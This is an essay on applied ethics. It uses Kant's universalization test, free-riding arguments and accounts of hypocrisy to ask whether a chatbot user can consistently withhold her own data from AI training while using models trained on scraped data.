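Immanuel Kant held that people should act only on maxims they could will as laws for everyone. A maxim is a personal rule that says what someone will do and why. On Korsgaard's reading, you test a maxim by asking whether your method would still work if everyone who shared your purpose used it. Suppose a man borrows money by falsely promising to repay it. His plan works only because other people don't do the same. If everyone who needed money did, nobody would believe such promises, and he couldn't get a loan that way.

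Korsgaard says the test shows whether a person's reason for acting is good enough. Two people can therefore do the same thing, such as switching off the same setting, and only one of them may pass. Mara could have any of these maxims:

1. To protect someone from a particular danger, I will withhold data that exposes them.
2. To stop companies from using anyone's data without consent, I will refuse all such use of mine.
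3. To get paid, I will withhold my data until the company pays me.
4. To support AI that serves the public, I will refuse this company and give my data to a public project.
5. To keep my privacy and still have a good chatbot, I will withhold my data, because others will supply enough.

If everyone withheld data that put someone in danger, many diagnoses and home addresses would disappear from training sets, but most text would remain. Mara's father would be safer, since the neighbour who brought him home would also keep quiet about him. The chatbot might get worse at answering her questions about dementia, and she cares about that too. But if she would accept worse answers for the sake of her father's safety, her maxim doesn't defeat itself. The danger has to be specific, because a vague fear that something might go wrong some day would cover nearly every post, and if everyone acted on it,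 developers would have little left to train on.

If everyone refused all use without consent, developers could train only on data they had permission to use, which is what the principled refuser wants. She would still have language models, such as those that Kandpal and colleagues trained on openly licensed text, but not her present chatbot. Her refusal passes the test, but she can keep using that chatbot only because other people don't refuse as she does.

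The principled refuser doesn't have to stop using her chatbot today. A resident who campaigns for a car-free town centre may drive there until the ban begins, but she can't then oppose the ban on the grounds that driving is convenient. Similarly, the refuser should support rules that require consent even if they make her chatbot worse. She also has more reason than most users to switch to a model trained on permitted data. If she would oppose any rule that threatened her chatbot, she probably wants consent only for her own data.

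People who refuse until they are paid would have more bargaining power if everyone joined them, because the company would have to pay or do without the data. Many would sell. In an experiment with 1,250 Americans reported in *Data marketplaces can increase the willingness to share social media data* (2025), over 62% were willing to sell their data from the social network X. The price might be disappointing, but that wouldn't make the maxim self-defeating. People holding out for payment can use the chatbot in the meantime, as a musician demanding royalties can listen to the radio. They should want others to be paid too, even if that makes their own subscriptions more expensive.

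If everyone refused the company and gave their data to a public project, the project would have more training data. Wildemann and Ambach (2026), in *Trust by Context, Not by Design?*, tested whether people would donate their data. They built a chatbot on Apertus, the Swiss model whose developers respect opt-outs, and had 205 Swiss residents ask it about upcoming ballot initiatives. Then they asked the participants to donate their anonymised conversations to train an open-source model, and 91.7% agreed.

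Some participants saw a label summarising how the project would use their data, and some got a dashboard for setting limits. Neither noticeably changed how many donated, although people with the dashboard used it to restrict what the project could do. In written answers, participants said they wanted to improve AI tools, support democracy or help research. The experiment didn't include a commercial company, so it can't show that the same people would have refused one. But far more people in the German survey on medical data supported sharing with academic researchers than with companies, so it is probably common to be willing to donate to a project like this one but not to a company.

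The last maxim fails because if everyone relied on others to supply the data, nobody would supply any, and there would be no good chatbot to use. Of the five reasons for refusing, only this one depends on other people not doing the same.

### Tennis on Sunday morning

The test also seems to rule out some innocent plans. Suppose you play tennis on Sunday mornings because the courts are empty. If everyone did that, the courts would be full, but nobody thinks you are doing anything wrong. In *Kantian Free Riding*, Wieland (2024) tries to explain how you differ from a fisherman like Cullity's, who lets others clean up a polluted lake.

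Wieland answers that you take account of what other people want. If too many others also preferred Sunday morning, you would play at another time. The fisherman stays at home whether or not the others would also prefer to. If he stayed at home only because the others enjoyed cleaning the lake and competed to collect the most plastic, Wieland would excuse him.

So relying on others for enough data can be innocent if they are glad to supply it. Some chatbot users knowingly leave training on because they want a better model, and Mara may let them. She can't say the same of people whose posts developers scraped without asking. Most of the public respondents in Loakman and Lin's survey opposed training without explicit consent. Wieland also thinks that caring about people's preferences includes making some effort to find out what they really want. His example is a husband who leaves the housework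 to his wife because she has stopped expecting any help. A user who never found the training setting is a little like the wife, because neither's silence shows that she is happy with the arrangement.

A defender of refusal could also object that not everyone would refuse. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) point out that society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, yet becoming one isn't wrong. They think it is better to ask what would happen if everyone felt free to become one. Most people don't want to be dentists, so that freedom does no harm.

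"The logic of universalization guides moral judgment" (Levine et al., 2020) examines cases in which an act is harmless until too many people do it. In one, 20 people fish in a lake and a more powerful hook becomes available. If fewer than three use it, nothing bad happens, but if more than seven do, the fish die out. The paper's model predicts that people will tend to judge the act wrong, even for one person, if the outcome would be worse when everyone who felt free to act did so than when nobody did. When participants considered several kinds of wrongdoing, 77% of responses to cases of this type accepted "if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad" as a good explanation, while 20% accepted an explanation based on harm. This is evidence about how people reason, and they could be reasoning badly.

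The earlier game with a million chatbot users has a similar threshold. In its second version, the first 100,000 contributions provided most of the benefit. Let $n$ now be the number of people who withhold their data, and let $U(n)$ be the average result per user. Then $U(0) = 9$, and $U(900{,}000)$ rises to $9.4$ because 900,000 people have kept their privacy and the chatbot is nearly as good. But $U(1{,}000{,}000) = 0$. Allowing anyone to refuse is therefore harmless in this game if at least a tenth of users would still contribute.

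Real data isn't interchangeable in this way, and the people who refuse may have had experiences that nobody else describes. But the Swiss and American experiments suggest that many people would contribute if asked, at least for a good cause or some money. So letting everyone refuse seems safe for ordinary data, although "others will supply enough" is a poor reason when those others never had a choice.

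### Choosing a flattering reason

Anyone who fails the test can describe her reason differently. Mara could say that she is protecting her father when she really just prefers that other people take the risk. One check is to ask whether she would still refuse if the company could guarantee to remove every detail that might identify him. If she would, protecting him wasn't her only reason.

In the American experiment, offering a tool that removed sensitive information didn't significantly change how many people were willing to sell their data. Perhaps they didn't trust the tool, or perhaps they were worried about something other than particular secrets.

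The danger explains why Mara withholds her forum posts, which are largely about her father, but not why she withholds her chats about pasta. If the setting covers all her chats at once, she can say she has no way to share only the harmless ones. If the company let her choose individual chats and she still shared none, she would need another reason, such as a wish to be paid or a dislike of the company. Without one, she would be relying on other users to share their harmless chats while she withheld hers.

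### Does she blame others for what she does herself?

People can act against what they say without being hypocrites. Isserow and Klein note that they may have changed their minds or given in to temptation. In *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame*, Fritz and Miller imagine that Jeff and Kate both cheat on the law school entrance exam. When Jeff reproaches Kate, she can reply, "Who are you to blame me?" But her reply would be much weaker if Jeff blamed himself too.

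Fritz and Miller therefore define a hypocrite as someone who has committed a fault and is disposed to blame others for it but not herself, with no good reason for the difference. Another of their characters, Nina, often lies out of weakness and feels awful every time, so she isn't a hypocrite when she blames other liars.

The philosopher R. Jay Wallace argued in 2010 that hypocrites lose their standing, or right, to blame others. Everyone has an interest in avoiding moral criticism. A hypocrite protects her own interest but not that of the people she criticises, and so treats theirs as less important. Fritz and Miller think this doesn't fully explain what is wrong with unspoken hypocritical blame, since it may never affect the person blamed. In their view, people have a right to blame each other because they are moral equals. A hypocrite rejects that equality when she exempts herself from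 blame, and so gives up the right. They compare her to a son who disowns his parents and later demands his inheritance.

Others think the problem with hypocrites is that they don't take the moral rule seriously, a view that Fritz and Miller (2021) contrast with this explanation. Both explanations lead to much the same question about Mara, which is whether she holds herself to the standard she applies to others.

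She blames developers for copying posts without asking, which she doesn't do herself. If she told a colleague that it was shameful to use a chatbot trained on scraped data, she would be a hypocrite unless she was equally ashamed of using one. But she could consistently criticise him for something she avoids, such as asking a chatbot to find a stranger's address.

Her complaint about her father's story is harder to defend. She blames developers for using the story without his permission, but she may not have asked him before she posted it. She can point out that she used a nickname and wanted help from other relatives, whereas the company wanted material for a product. These differences justify blaming the company more than herself, but not exempting herself completely. Under Fritz and Miller's account, she could still criticise the company if she would feel some guilt once a friend raised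 the matter and would consider taking posts down.

The company might also tell Mara that she helps to pay for what it does. *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame* discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who distinguished two ways to silence a critic: "Look who's talking" and "You're involved in it yourself". Cohen thought being involved in an act could be enough to disqualify a person from condemning it. *A Unified Account* replies that involvement disqualifies a critic only when it shows she isn't committed to the value she appeals to. A $20 subscription is weak evidence that Mara lacks that commitment, especially if she supports rules that would restrict the company. And a company that scrapes other people's websites but forbids scraping of its own has little standing to call her a hypocrite.

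Even if Mara were a hypocrite, her complaint could still be true, and people who don't use chatbots, such as her father, could make it. She would also keep her right to refuse the use of her data. A burglar may lock his own front door, even though he would sound hypocritical if he criticized other burglars for stealing.

### Using what you can't avoid

Critics of AI who use it sometimes reply that nobody can live without using something objectionable. In early 2026 the writer Cory Doctorow, who had used a language model, dismissed objections to it as "purity culture". The blog post *a critique of a critique of llms and technology critique in general* (2026) observes that his opponents didn't believe in perfect purity either. In *Acting ethically in an imperfect world*, an online discussion of the dispute, one participant suggests that people should give up only what they could do without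 indefinitely.

This is a reasonable defence for someone whose bank answers letters with a model, or whose employer requires her to use one. Under Fritz and Miller's definition, having no real alternative could be a good reason for her to blame herself less than she blames people who have an alternative. The defence is weaker for someone who uses a chatbot because it is convenient, when a model trained on permitted data would answer the question nearly as well. The participant's rule also lets people decide what they can't do without, and most of them will include things they don't need.

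Mara has to allow others any excuse she allows herself. If she calls her own use unavoidable because she needs advice at night, she can't call it a betrayal of everyone in the training data when a colleague uses a model because he needs help writing letters in his second language.

Some accusations of hypocrisy compare people's views on one issue with their conduct on another. *an open letter to cory doctorow* complains that many people who passionately oppose generative AI still eat meat. Eating meat may be wrong, but it wouldn't make them hypocrites about AI, because it doesn't break the rule they accuse AI companies of breaking.

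### Five refusers and three charges

In this table, each person withholds her data for one of the five reasons and keeps using a chatbot trained on scraped data.

| Why she refuses | Are her beliefs contradictory? | Does her policy fail if everyone adopts it? | Is she a hypocrite? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A particular danger | No. She can think most training is harmless. | No. Dangerous details would disappear and most text would remain. | Only if she excuses herself for exposing the same people. |
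| All use without consent is wrong | No, unless she also thinks that using such models is always wrong but that her own use is fine. | Her refusal doesn't, but her continued use does, because the chatbot wouldn't exist. | Yes, if she blames other users and not herself. |
| She wants to be paid | No. She can want a share without thinking that unpaid training is wrong. | No. The company would have to pay or do without. | Only if she condemns unpaid use of her data but defends unpaid use of other people's. |
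| She prefers a public project | No. She objects to the company, not to training. | No. The project would get more data. | Yes, if she blames others for supporting the company while excusing her own subscription. |
| Others will supply enough | No. She may be right that they will. | Yes, unless she refuses only because enough others are glad to contribute. | Only if she blames others for holding back. Otherwise she is unfair but not a hypocrite. |
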